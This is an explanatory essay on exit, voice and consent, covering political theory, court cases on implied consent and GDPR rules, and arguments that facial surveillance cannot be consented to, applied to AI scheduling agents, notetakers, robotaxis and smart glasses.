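Even so, Warren (2011) argues in *Voting with Your Feet* that the ability to leave can be an effective form of power that takes little effort to use, particularly for people without voice. He thinks democratic theorists have wrongly left the study of exit to economists. As Schoppa summarises the argument, speaking up in a large organisation takes education, time and connections, and people who lack them mostly stay silent. Warren wants public policy to give everyone the choices that rich people already have, for example through vouchers that parents can spend at any school.

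The law professor Ilya Somin makes a similar case for "foot voting", or choosing a government by choosing where to live. People who move decide the outcome for themselves, whereas a single ballot has almost no chance of deciding an election. In Cato Unbound's *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough*, Somin adds that emigration is probably the only political choice available to the roughly one-third of the world's population living under authoritarian regimes.

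The calendar example supports them. A person who can leave and knows how much she loses by staying never has to lose more than she would by leaving. An easy exit therefore limits the damage even when it gives her no leverage. If changing teams took half an hour, no colleague would have to lose more than half an hour, however little the manager cared about complaints.

Somin also disputes Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice. He says this happens only if the people who leave could force reforms that the others couldn't, prefer leaving even though their objections would probably succeed, and have a way out that the others lack. Somin doubts that the first two conditions often hold together, since people who can get what they want by asking have no need to move. But Clark and colleagues' game shows how both can hold. Objecting takes effort, and wealthy parents who could make a public school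 improve may find it easier to pay for a private one.

Somin cites peer-reviewed studies which found that voucher schemes improved the public schools that some pupils left. He attributes this to policymakers wanting to keep the tax revenue of families who might otherwise leave. This is a good reason to expect exit to improve organisations that need the people who leave, but a delivery company loses no revenue when a pedestrian changes her route.

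Making it cheaper to leave can also be hard. Somin, writing for the Mercatus Center (2020), says giving more authority to local governments would reduce moving costs, because moving to the next town is easier than moving to another state. He also acknowledges that Americans, especially poor ones, have become less able to move in recent decades, which he blames on zoning and occupational licensing laws.

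### Can costly exit make protest stronger?

In Clark and colleagues' game, people who cannot leave have no power. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* reaches much the same result for a different reason. In that model, members who speak up win a share of what the organisation saves by preventing their exit, so if nobody would leave, there is nothing to share. Schoppa replies that both models assume people have already organised, when the difficulty of leaving may be what makes them organise.

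He describes two ways this can happen, drawing on work by the political scientist Luis Medina. The first is a sudden shock, such as a dictator multiplying the price of water by five. This hurts everyone at once, since nobody can stop drinking water, and gives each person more reason to protest and to expect that others will. The second is through social ties. People who stay in the same neighbourhood or workplace for years get to know each other, which makes them easier to bring together.

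Protest can then work without any threat to leave, because it gives rulers information. A ruler doesn't know in advance how far the price of water can rise, and may pull back at the first signs of unrest. A protest can also wear its target down. Clark et al. assume that an objection burdens the government equally whether or not it gives way, so the burden cannot affect its answer. But if the manager's colleagues complained every week until the bookings stopped, the manager could save time by giving way.

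Schoppa concludes that organisations respond best when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible, and worst in between, where leaving is too hard to be a threat but people are not desperate enough to organise. He derives this pattern from theory and calls for experiments to test it. The voucher studies Somin cites are some evidence against it, since vouchers are Schoppa's main example of a policy that moves people into this middle range. Earlier tests of Hirschman's ideas had also settled little. A review also titled *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000) called the results "somewhat disappointing".

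If Schoppa is right, the ten colleagues are in the bad middle. It isn't worth spending four hours to avoid losing one, and an hour a month matters less than the price of water, so they are less likely to protest. But they know each other, and once they learn about the agent they could go to the manager together.

Even a determined group needs a way to protest. Its members have to know what is harming them and who is responsible, and be able to speak without being punished. Someone with authority over the agent has to receive the complaint and have a reason to care about it. Elections give democratic governments such a reason, and Schoppa notes that some rulers of early agricultural societies set up councils because they could not otherwise tell how much tax their peasants could bear. The user of an AI agent has no comparable need to know how it affects bystanders, and few agent systems document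 any way for outsiders to complain. Pedestrians who each lose a few seconds to a delivery robot are also strangers to one another, and may not know whose robot it is.

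## When does the law refuse to infer consent from staying?

People with no leverage over an agent's user can sometimes sue that user, who may argue that they could have left. Defendants made the same argument about buses, factories and hospitals long before AI agents existed, and judges have sometimes accepted it.

### A passenger on a bus

Two sheriff's officers boarded a bus from Miami to Atlanta during a stop in Fort Lauderdale. One carried a pistol in a pouch. They had no particular reason to suspect Terrance Bostick, but they checked his ticket and asked to search his luggage. The trial court accepted that they told him he could refuse. He agreed to the search, and they found cocaine.

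The Florida Supreme Court sided with Bostick, reasoning that no passenger would have felt free to get off a bus that was about to leave, so the officers had "seized" him without the suspicion the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Florida v. Bostick* (1991). Bostick was going to Atlanta and would have stayed on the bus even with no police aboard, so his confinement was "the natural result of his decision to take the bus" and did not show whether the officers had coerced him. The Court held that the proper test was whether a reasonable passenger would feel free to decline the officers' request or otherwise end the encounter.

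Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted this test but thought Bostick plainly met it. One officer partly blocked the aisle, refusing to answer might have made the officers more suspicious, and getting off the bus could have left Bostick stranded. Marshall added that a person who chooses to enter a room with one exit does not give the police permission to stand in front of it.

The Court sent the case back to Florida, where Bostick lost. Three justices dissented in *Bostick v. State* (1992) because they thought he had not been free to decline. Ten years later the U.S. Supreme Court held in another bus case, *United States v. Drayton*, that officers need not tell passengers they may refuse. The outcome of such cases therefore depends largely on what judges imagine a reasonable passenger knows and feels.

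These rulings are hard on people who cannot leave, but they don't treat staying as consent. Bostick said yes when the officers asked him a question. The Court also asked whether he could refuse and keep his seat instead of whether he could leave, which is a better question for anyone who has their own reasons for being where they are.

### A phone in a pocket

FBI agents investigating a string of robberies obtained 12,898 records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been over 127 days. They got them from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the police. The doctrine comes from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers.

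In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five of the nine justices refused to extend the third-party doctrine to cell phone location records. They gave two reasons why Carpenter had not really shared his location. Carrying a phone is "indispensable to participation in modern society", and a phone leaves a trail of locations even if its owner does nothing but switch it on. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that these were the carriers' business records, which customers neither owned nor controlled.

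This left open what would happen if someone had switched on an optional feature, a question the Court answered in June 2026. Police looking for a bank robber had used a warrant to get Google's Location History data for phones near the bank. Location History is a service that logs a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had chosen to share his movements by turning it on. Only about a third of Google's account holders had done so, which supposedly showed that people could live without it.

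In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might get the data. The Court also doubted that the number of users could settle the matter. It asked whether 80 percent would be enough to make a service indispensable if a third is too few, and whether people would lose their protection when the service became less popular.

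Both cases limit what the police may take, but not what companies may collect. The justices in Carpenter's case also called their decision narrow and did not restrict ordinary security cameras. But the reasoning about choice applies more widely. If a manager points out that two people managed to change teams last year, that is little evidence that the other ten are free to do so.

### Taking a known risk

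Assumption of risk is the rule that a person who knowingly and voluntarily faces a danger cannot recover damages when it injures them. Employers could once use this rule to make almost the same argument as the manager.

In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900), a worker complained that hatchets might fall on him from new drying racks. His employer told him to use the racks or leave. He stayed, and a hatchet fell on him. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then chief justice of Massachusetts, held that the worker had accepted the risk, even though he stayed partly for fear of losing his job.

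Britain's House of Lords had reached the opposite conclusion nine years earlier, in *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891). A man was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew about the danger and kept working until a stone fell on him. The Lords held that continuing to work despite knowing the danger did not mean he had agreed to bear the consequences of his employer's negligence. In the United States, Congress abolished the defence in 1939 for railway workers suing their employers, and workers' compensation schemes made it largely irrelevant for most other employees.

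The rule is easier to defend when the activity is optional. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a young man watched others tumble on the Flopper, a Coney Island ride with a moving belt that threw people off their feet, then got on and broke his kneecap. New York's highest court ruled against him, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home".

In *Marshall v. Ranne* (1974), a neighbour's boar had charged at a Texan man many times before it bit him as he walked from his house to his car. The neighbour argued that the man had known the risk and gone outside anyway. The Texas Supreme Court rejected this argument because the man's only alternative was to stay shut inside his own house. A pedestrian who has to share the pavement with delivery robots is in a similar but milder position.

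"Coming to the nuisance" is the related argument that people who move next to an existing noise or smell cannot complain about it. English courts do not accept it as a defence. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen of a confectioner who had been using noisy mortars there for more than twenty years, and the doctor still won. American courts tend to treat who arrived first as one factor among several. In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb* (1972), the Arizona Supreme Court made a cattle feedlot move away from a retirement town, but made the developer, who had expanded the town towards the feedlot, pay for the move.

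An employee who joins the manager's team after reading about the scheduling agent has come to the nuisance, but the ten colleagues were on the team before the agent arrived.

### Forms people sign

Even a signature may not establish consent. When Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center in 1956, he signed a form releasing the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. A jury still found that he knew or should have known what the form meant, and the trial court ruled for the hospital.

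In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It accepted the jury's finding and asked whether the law should enforce such a release at all. It held that a release is invalid if the transaction has some or all of these features:

1. The business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation.
2. It provides a service of great public importance, which some people need as a practical necessity.
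3. It offers the service to anyone who meets its standards.
4. It has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
5. It uses a standard form and does not let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
6. The customer's person or property comes under its control.

The hospital had all six. The court observed that an admission room "contains no bargaining table", and that a patient is in no position to look for another hospital. But it did not object to private, voluntary deals in which one party takes on a risk for a price. A California appeal court later enforced a release signed by a skydiver, in *Hulsey v. Elsinore Parachute Center* (1985).

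Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract term as unconscionable. The best-known test comes from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), about a shop in Washington, D.C. that sold furniture on credit. If a customer missed a payment on one item, the shop's contracts let it repossess everything she had bought there and not fully paid off. The appeal court defined unconscionability as the absence of meaningful choice together with terms unreasonably favourable to the other side, so a lack of choice is not enough by itself. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply that test.

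Without that second requirement, most standard forms would be open to challenge. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger from Washington State was hurt on a ship. Her ticket required passengers to sue in Florida, across the country. Nobody had negotiated this term, but the U.S. Supreme Court enforced it. The passenger and her husband had conceded that they had notice of the term, and the majority presumed that they could have rejected the contract. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that many passengers would see the term only after buying a ticket they could not return for a refund.

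### Freely given consent in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It allows organisations to process personal data only on one of six grounds, including consent. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person must express it through a clear affirmative act. Recital 32, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. So a person cannot give this kind of consent merely by staying.

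Recital 42 adds that consent is not free if a person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Recital 43 warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power between the parties, as between a citizen and a public authority. It also presumes that consent is not free if a company requires users to consent to data processing that the service does not need.

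The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these ideas to offices in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It thinks employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, but gives an example where they can. A film crew wants to film part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for their consent. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming and suffers no penalty.

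Facebook and Instagram became the subject of a dispute over whether an alternative is still equivalent if people have to pay for it. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice said that Meta's users must be able to refuse data processing the service does not need without giving up the service entirely, and that Meta should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta told European users to accept personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription starting at €9.99.

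The Board responded with an opinion on "consent or pay" in April 2024. It concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer users only a choice between consenting and paying. It said they should consider adding a free option with advertising that uses less personal data or none. One reason was that a person who neither consents nor pays loses access to the service, which can be a serious detriment if her social life or professional contacts depend on it. Simmons made much the same point about emigrants who cannot take their friends with them.

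In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms. The Commission found that between March and November 2024 Meta had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta introduced a version with less personalised advertising in November 2024. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would change the choice again from January 2026, letting users either share all their data and see fully personalised advertising or share less and see less personalised advertising.

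The 2024 opinion covers only large platforms, so it does not settle whether a newspaper may offer readers the same two options. It also goes further than the California court in Tunkl's case, which counted the lack of a paid alternative against the hospital. The Board thinks that even offering one is often not enough.

### Someone else's notetaker

People who find an AI notetaker in a meeting have to decide quickly whether to stay. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, but courts can infer that consent from a person's staying. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), about stockbrokers who recorded clients' calls, the California Supreme Court explained that a business complies if it announces the recording at the start. A caller who objects can end the call.

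So it matters what the announcement says. Justin Brewer joined a Zoom call in February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter.ai's notetaker. According to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*, he did not know that Otter would store and use what he said. Otter's customers can have an email sent to participants before a meeting, but that feature is off by default. Even someone who knew about the recording would have had to read the privacy policy to learn that Otter might train its models on it. Brewer sued in August 2025, and others brought similar claims.

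Otter argues that it is not an eavesdropper because it only provides a service at the direction of the meeting's host. This defence does not depend on Brewer having agreed. *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), by the law firm Baird Holm, reports that in August a federal court in California let the plaintiffs go ahead with the claim that Otter was a third party to the meeting. They had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing its models.

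In an earlier case about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders by phone, Judge Susan Illston used a broader test. She asked whether the vendor was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, rather than whether it was merely an extension of the restaurant (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

Another defence relies on the host's consent. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows an interception if one party to the conversation agrees. Bleicher and Landis note an exception for interceptions made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff suing Granola argues that the exception applies because of the company's alleged violations of California law. If that argument fails, the host's consent is enough for the whole meeting under federal law, though not under California law.

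Companies have done better against their own users. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a judge dismissed a claim about voice data because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. Bleicher and Landis describe *Thele v. Google*, in which users complained that Google had switched on AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet without asking them. The court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury and could not seek an injunction against features they could turn off. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. Brewer, by contrast, had not opened an account, and participants in a Granola user's meeting have no comparable setting to change.

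Outsiders who are recorded do not always win, either. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a case in which an AI phone service transcribed patients' calls to dental clinics, allegedly without their knowledge. In January a federal court in Illinois dismissed the claim, which relied only on the federal Wiretap Act. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that some claims against Otter were also dismissed because several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

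The August ruling came before trial, so the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The ruling did not decide whether someone who notices a visible notetaker and stays has consented. Otter has a better argument on that point than Granola because, as Barnes & Thornburg observe, it at least sends a visible bot into the meeting. But someone who sees the bot taking notes knows only about the notes, and agreeing to them is different from agreeing to help train a company's models.

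The kind of meeting also matters. Plaintiffs told the court that Otter had recorded job interviews and medical consultations even after participants tried to disable the notetaker, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026). If the bot keeps recording after a job applicant objects, she can refuse only by leaving the interview, and she may lose the job if she does.

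### What a court might make of the ten colleagues

Managers can usually decide who gets a meeting room without anyone's consent, so the ten colleagues would probably have no claim under any of these laws. The GDPR might cover the agent's use of their calendar data, but it would not give them the rooms. Still, if the manager argues that the colleagues consented, the cases are a good guide to how strong that argument is.

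The most obvious problem is the lack of notice. The worker in the axe factory knew about the racks, and the cruise passengers conceded that they had notice of the term on their ticket, but the colleagues see only a full calendar. An email announcing the agent and setting a deadline for objections would bring them closer to the callers in California, who hear an announcement and stay on the line. The email would still not satisfy the GDPR's definition of consent, because silence does not count as consent even after notice.

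Bargaining power also counts against the manager, who may decide the colleagues' pay. Necessity is less clear. The colleagues need their jobs and rooms to do them in, but they don't need this particular team the way Tunkl needed a hospital.

The colleagues haven't agreed to lose an hour a month, in writing or otherwise, and the small size of the loss doesn't change that. The small loss does help the manager, because it is much less serious than an injury from a falling stone. A court would be unlikely to call it unconscionable if the colleagues had agreed to it in writing.

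Changing teams takes the equivalent of 4 hours and is not an equal alternative to staying. Under the test from Bostick's case, the difficulty of leaving would not matter much, because it comes from having a job and not from anything the manager did. A colleague would still need some way to say no and remain on the team. The manager could keep a couple of rooms out of the agent's reach, or let each colleague mark meetings that the agent must not displace. Either would use up some of the manager's 5 hours.

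## Why do some scholars hold that certain surveillance cannot be consented to?

If the manager told the ten colleagues about the agent and let them refuse without a penalty, it would be hard to deny that those who accepted had consented to losing an hour a month. Some scholars think that nobody can validly consent to certain other practices, however clear the notice or easy the opt-out. They call these practices inconsentable. Their main example is facial surveillance, which uses cameras and software to recognise people's faces and track where they go.

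### How much consent a practice needs

The idea comes from law professor Nancy Kim's book *Consentability*. In the chapter *A Consentability Framework* (2019), Kim asks when the state should stop people from consenting to something. She starts from autonomy because she thinks consent exists to protect and promote it. Witmer-Rich's *Consentability, Autonomy, and Self-Actualization* (2020) quotes her definition of autonomy as "freedom to move, act or think without assistance or constraint". By this definition, a choice threatens a person's autonomy if it leaves them with fewer options later.

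Like Simmons, Kim holds that to consent, a person must deliberately show that they agree, do so voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. In *What Does it Mean to Consent?* (2019), the book's first chapter, she describes knowledge as perhaps the hardest condition to assess, because biases can affect people's decisions and time may pass between agreeing to something and experiencing it.

The more seriously an activity threatens a person's autonomy, the freer and better informed their consent must be. Kim ranks harm to the body or mind as the most serious threat and puts limits on property near the bottom, with physical compulsion and the loss of legal rights in between. Zacks (2020) explains in *Contract Consentability* that the threat's duration, the size of its effects and the kind of pain it causes also matter. Someone agreeing to an amputation needs to understand far more, and be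 under far less pressure, than someone renting a car, who may need to know little more than the price and the main terms.

People sometimes say yes without being free or informed enough for the threat involved. Kim calls this defective consent in a set of slides also titled *What Does It Mean to Consent?*. A court or regulator then sets the terms instead of the two sides. She thinks the law already recognises defective consent without using the name. For example, a doctor who operates without any consent commits battery, while one who gets the patient's agreement without properly informing them is liable only for negligence.

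Kim also asks whether an activity's benefits to society outweigh its harms. If they don't, the state might forbid the activity even when people can validly consent to it.

### The argument about faces

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog applied these ideas to facial surveillance in Loyola Law Review's *Consentability Symposium* (2020), a collection of responses to Kim's book. Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, go further than Kim and argue that nobody can validly consent to it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

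1. The more an activity threatens a person's autonomy, the better they must understand its risks before they can validly consent.
2. Facial surveillance seriously threatens autonomy.
3. Nobody can understand its risks well enough.
4. So nobody can validly consent to facial surveillance.
5. Everyone shares an interest in obscurity, meaning in being hard to find or identify, and facial surveillance damages this interest even for people who refuse it.
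6. One person's permission cannot settle what happens to an interest that other people share.
7. So individual consent could not justify facial surveillance even if it were valid.

The claim that nobody can validly consent (4) depends on the risks being too hard to understand (3). If someone found a way to explain the risks properly, 4 would fail, but the claim that valid consent would not be enough (7) would be unaffected because it depends only on 5 and 6.

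Neither conclusion shows that governments should ban facial surveillance. Governments do many things without individual consent, such as collecting taxes, and defend them on other grounds. An argument for a ban must also show that facial surveillance does more harm than good and that milder rules would not work. Hartzog and Selinger believe both, but someone could accept all seven steps above and still want a law that allows some uses.

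### Can people understand the risks?

In 2019 researchers at IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of face images meant to make computer vision less biased. As Xiang (2022) recounts in *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”*, the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their licences covered copyright, but the people who later sued had not consented to the use of their images for training facial recognition. Someone who had posted a holiday photo years earlier could hardly have predicted that use, and the friends in it may not have known that the photo was online.

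Faces are unusually easy to use for surveillance. In Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog observes that they are hard to hide and, unlike fingerprints, visible from far away. Databases that match names to faces, such as driving licence records, already exist. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, adds that facial recognition removes the anonymity of video footage, so someone can combine recordings into a detailed psychological profile. A person who agrees to one camera therefore has to guess what every later camera and database might add. In Tech Policy Press' *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, Hartzog also says that consent "breaks down at scale", partly because it leaves people with so many choices.

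But people can consent to risks that nobody understands. A volunteer in the first human trial of a drug knows that neither she nor the doctors can say what it will do to her, and knowing this seems to be enough for her to consent. If consent requires only that people understand what they are agreeing to and how to refuse, a shopper who knows that a shop will scan her face and may share the scan can consent to it, even if she cannot foresee the results. Selinger and Hartzog therefore need Kim's more demanding requirement to argue that she cannot consent.

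There is good reason to demand more of consent to a face scan than of consent to a drug trial. The drug volunteer can leave the trial, which an ethics committee has reviewed, but the shopper cannot change her face or call back copies of the scan. This is also an argument for safeguards. If the shop had to delete every scan within a day and could not share any, the risks would be much easier to understand. So step 3 is plausible for facial surveillance with few limits on later use, but less plausible as a claim about all facial surveillance.

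### Why one person's agreement exposes others

Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?* describes a blog where Hartzog keeps photos of his family. Anyone could open it, but a stranger is unlikely to find it because Google doesn't list it and the posts don't use full names. The blog stays private because finding or identifying someone takes effort, and people rely on the same protection when they complain about their boss in a crowded restaurant. Facial recognition removes much of that effort, and so could an AI agent that searches overnight for a family's photos.

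Hartzog compares an unidentified person to a needle in a haystack, and argues that the haystack shrinks whenever someone agrees to facial recognition. Suppose 50 people work in a building that has no visitors, and a camera at the door recognises anyone who has enrolled. If ten enrol, a face the camera doesn't recognise could belong to any of the other 40. Once 49 have enrolled, it can belong only to the last employee, so the camera's owner can identify her even though she refused. Each of the others may have had a sensible reason to enrol, such as not having to carry a badge, and none of them alone did her much harm.

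Solon Barocas and Karen Levy call this sort of connection a privacy dependency. According to a summary of their account in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, an observer can learn about people from their ties to others, their similarities to others or their differences from others. The last employee in the building is an example of the third kind, because her difference from the others reveals something about her.

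DNA testing is another example. A testing company asks one customer for permission to process a genetic profile, but police now routinely search such profiles to find the customer's distant relatives. People's disclosures can also expose strangers who resemble them. If a few hundred shoppers tell a supermarket that they are pregnant, it can learn what pregnant customers tend to buy and guess which other shoppers are pregnant. Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum earlier called this a "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people disclose can determine what others infer about everyone else.

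Requiring people to get permission from everyone they might expose would go too far, because nobody could then publish a memoir. An identical twin who discloses his genome also discloses his brother's, and it is not obvious that either brother should be able to stop the other. Step 6 therefore shows that individual permission cannot settle questions about a shared interest, but it leaves open how to settle them.

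In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose collective consent assemblies for decisions about data, partly because different users' data is interlinked. An assembly would let people decide together about something they share. But some people would still disagree with it, and by Simmons's standard they would not have consented unless they had first agreed to accept its decisions.

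### How small intrusions change what people accept

A camera in a doorbell or a pair of glasses usually does little immediate harm. Selinger and Hartzog have since called such small intrusions "privacy nicks", as opposed to serious ones such as using a face-search website to stalk someone.

They think that nicks weaken the legal protection of privacy as well as privacy itself. American law often protects only the privacy that people can reasonably expect. A nick is usually too minor to win a lawsuit over, so it continues, and people get used to it and expect less privacy. The next intrusion, though slightly bigger, no longer violates their expectations. For example, security cameras once seemed very invasive, but now few people notice them.

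This makes consent less informative, because people who are used to being watched may agree to more watching only because they have stopped expecting anything else. Puryear counts people who stay in a country from inertia as staying willingly, and so might see no problem with that. But a company that has spent years getting customers used to cameras can't treat their lack of objection as independent evidence that the cameras are harmless.

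In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even seemingly benign uses of facial recognition begin to normalize it, and that this normalization makes mass surveillance nearly inevitable under current American law. He concludes that only a ban would be enough.

Public acceptance of some uses of facial recognition has not stopped lawmakers from restricting others. Xiang reports that people now commonly unlock their phones with their faces, and that demand for private security cameras with facial recognition has kept growing. Yet many American states and cities have restricted its use by police and other public agencies. Normalisation is a real danger, but it can be resisted without banning every use of the technology.

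### The robotaxi and the passer-by

Sella-Villa (2026), in *The Third-Party Privacy Problem*, imagines someone standing on a street corner as a driverless taxi crosses in front of them. The taxi's software has to work out that they are a person and not a mailbox, how close they are, and whether they are on the pavement or in the road. It tracks them briefly and stores some of the data, which the company later uses to train future taxis.

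The third-party privacy problem arises when a technology collects personal data from people who neither use a service nor take part in it. Sella-Villa avoids the name "bystander privacy" because it suggests that the collection is accidental, when a driverless taxi cannot work without it. A human driver would also see passers-by, but would soon forget them. Sella-Villa thinks privacy becomes an issue once a company uses the data for anything beyond immediate safe driving. People who object must either give up their privacy or stay away from public places.

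Europe's rules on personal data are among the world's strictest, but the GDPR covers only information about an "identified or identifiable" person. A taxi company may know that a group of schoolchildren crosses a certain road at three o'clock without being able to identify any of them, and knowing which group someone belongs to has typically not been enough for the law to apply. Some scholars have concluded that data protection law would normally not cover people in the passer-by's position.

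Even if the company can identify the passer-by, it may not need consent. Sella-Villa cites the law professor Philipp Hacker, who points out that companies can rely on other legal grounds. They could argue that the data makes traffic safer, or that they have an interest in improving their software.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats vehicle safety systems, including their external sensors, as high-risk AI, which may subject them to data rules beyond those in the GDPR. Sella-Villa considers the Act the strongest protection available to third parties but still finds it inadequate. One difficulty is that removing details about pedestrians from the data can make the safety systems work less well, so a company that collects less data to protect passers-by's privacy may have to accept a less safe car.

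Whether people can be identified also depends on who has the footage. Sella-Villa cites a 2025 report that the Los Angeles police had published crime footage from a Waymo robotaxi. A taxi company may not know who a pedestrian is, but the police can compare her picture with their own records.

Selinger and Hartzog's argument applies to the taxi if the company keeps the footage for years and others can search it for faces, because the pedestrian and everyone else who used the street then lose some of their obscurity. It doesn't apply if the taxi detects her, brakes and deletes the data, since she benefits and is no easier to find afterwards. Requiring each pedestrian's consent would stop the taxis from driving, but it wouldn't show whether the safety benefits justified the data collection.

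### Is this paternalism?

In 2019 Facebook announced that it would leave facial recognition off for new users unless they turned it on. The Federal Trade Commission had recently fined the company $5 billion and ordered it to obtain users' "affirmative express consent". Hartzog and Selinger (2019), in *Why You Can’t Really Consent to Facebook’s Facial Recognition*, give Facebook some credit, since people typically don't like being told what to do. But they think the new policy rests on a superficial view of consent.

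A Facebook user might reply that she is an adult and can decide for herself. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gives the best defence of that position. As Witmer-Rich explains, Feinberg thinks a person has authority over his own life much as a state has over its territory. He may even trade away his future freedom, because the life he puts at risk "belongs to him and to no one else". On this view, he does not need to prove to the state that he has understood every risk.

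Witmer-Rich also questions how Kim measures threats to autonomy. A man who becomes a priest gives up marriage, children and many other careers, whereas a car salesman keeps those options open. It would be odd to conclude that the priest's choice is worse for his autonomy, since some of the most valuable choices are valuable partly because they rule out others.

These objections are strong against the claim that people can't consent because they can't grasp the risks, but much weaker against the argument about obscurity. Feinberg gives people this authority only where "the interests of others are not involved". If a user's choice also makes it easier to identify people who refused, the state can protect those people without claiming to know what is best for the user.

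### Useful systems and people left out of the data

Selinger and Hartzog are sceptical that consent can justify any use of facial recognition, including verification, which checks whether a face belongs to one particular person. The most familiar example, unlocking a phone, is a difficult case for them. If the phone stores its owner's face data only on the device and uses it only to unlock the screen, she can understand this well enough, can use a passcode instead, and doesn't help anyone identify her neighbours. Steps 3 and 5 then both look false. The only remaining objection is that she is getting used to facial recognition, which is a weak reason for saying that she cannot consent to unlocking her own phone.

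Zacks raises a related problem for Kim, who asks how an activity threatens autonomy before comparing its benefits with its harms. Zacks's example is a used-car loan with a very high interest rate. Half of the borrowers fail to repay and lose the car, but the other half keep it and can use it to get to work. Since nobody knows in advance who will repay, a ban takes away every borrower's chance of owning a car. Zacks thinks Kim should count such gains in autonomy alongside the threats. The same reasoning would favour glasses that tell a blind person which of their friends has just walked in.

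Alice Xiang, the head of AI ethics at Sony, objects that being left out of the data doesn't protect people from AI. She argues that people who want to be "unseen" by AI can end up "mis-seen", because systems that have learned from few pictures of a group tend to be worse at recognising its members, and police and companies use them on that group anyway. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a faulty facial recognition match. He was jailed for ten days and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence.

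Hartzog replies that accuracy would not make facial recognition acceptable. In Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, he calls it "incredibly harmful when it’s inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets". His reply is reasonable for police use, where Xiang agrees that a ban would resolve the tension. Under a ban, police could not have used the software to arrest Parks.

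The reply is less convincing for other kinds of computer vision. A self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, and nobody is safer if it fails. If too few people with dark skin appear in its training images, it may be worse at detecting them, and a rule that nobody can consent to being in such images could add to the problem. Xiang suggests considering a right not to be disproportionately mis-seen, separate from any right to keep data hidden. Selinger and Hartzog could accept such a right if pedestrian detection doesn't identify anyone, since their argument is about being found and identified. A rule for robotaxis would then have to let the company collect varied images of pedestrians while preventing it from identifying them.

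### Which AI agents raise the same problem?

Selinger and Hartzog's argument works because people cannot tell what will eventually happen to them if they agree, and because those who agree make things worse for those who don't. The argument is even stronger if the effects are hard to undo.

Smart glasses clearly have both features if their AI agent recognises strangers on the street, looks them up and records where it saw them. Only the wearer has agreed to this. Even if the wearer could stop and ask each stranger, nobody could say who might eventually search the records. The people who agreed would also make it easier to identify the others by elimination or through their friends. A blind wearer could get much of the benefit from a version that names only friends who have enrolled and immediately discards every other face.

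It is unclear whether people can meaningfully consent to an AI notetaker. The people in a meeting are few and know each other, so the host can ask all of them. If the notetaker writes a summary and deletes the recording, participants can easily understand what they are agreeing to. The risks are much harder to judge if the company keeps recordings of their voices to train its models or to recognise them in other meetings. Participants may also discuss someone absent, such as a colleague who is ill, and their consent does not cover her, although people also discussed absent colleagues before notetakers existed.

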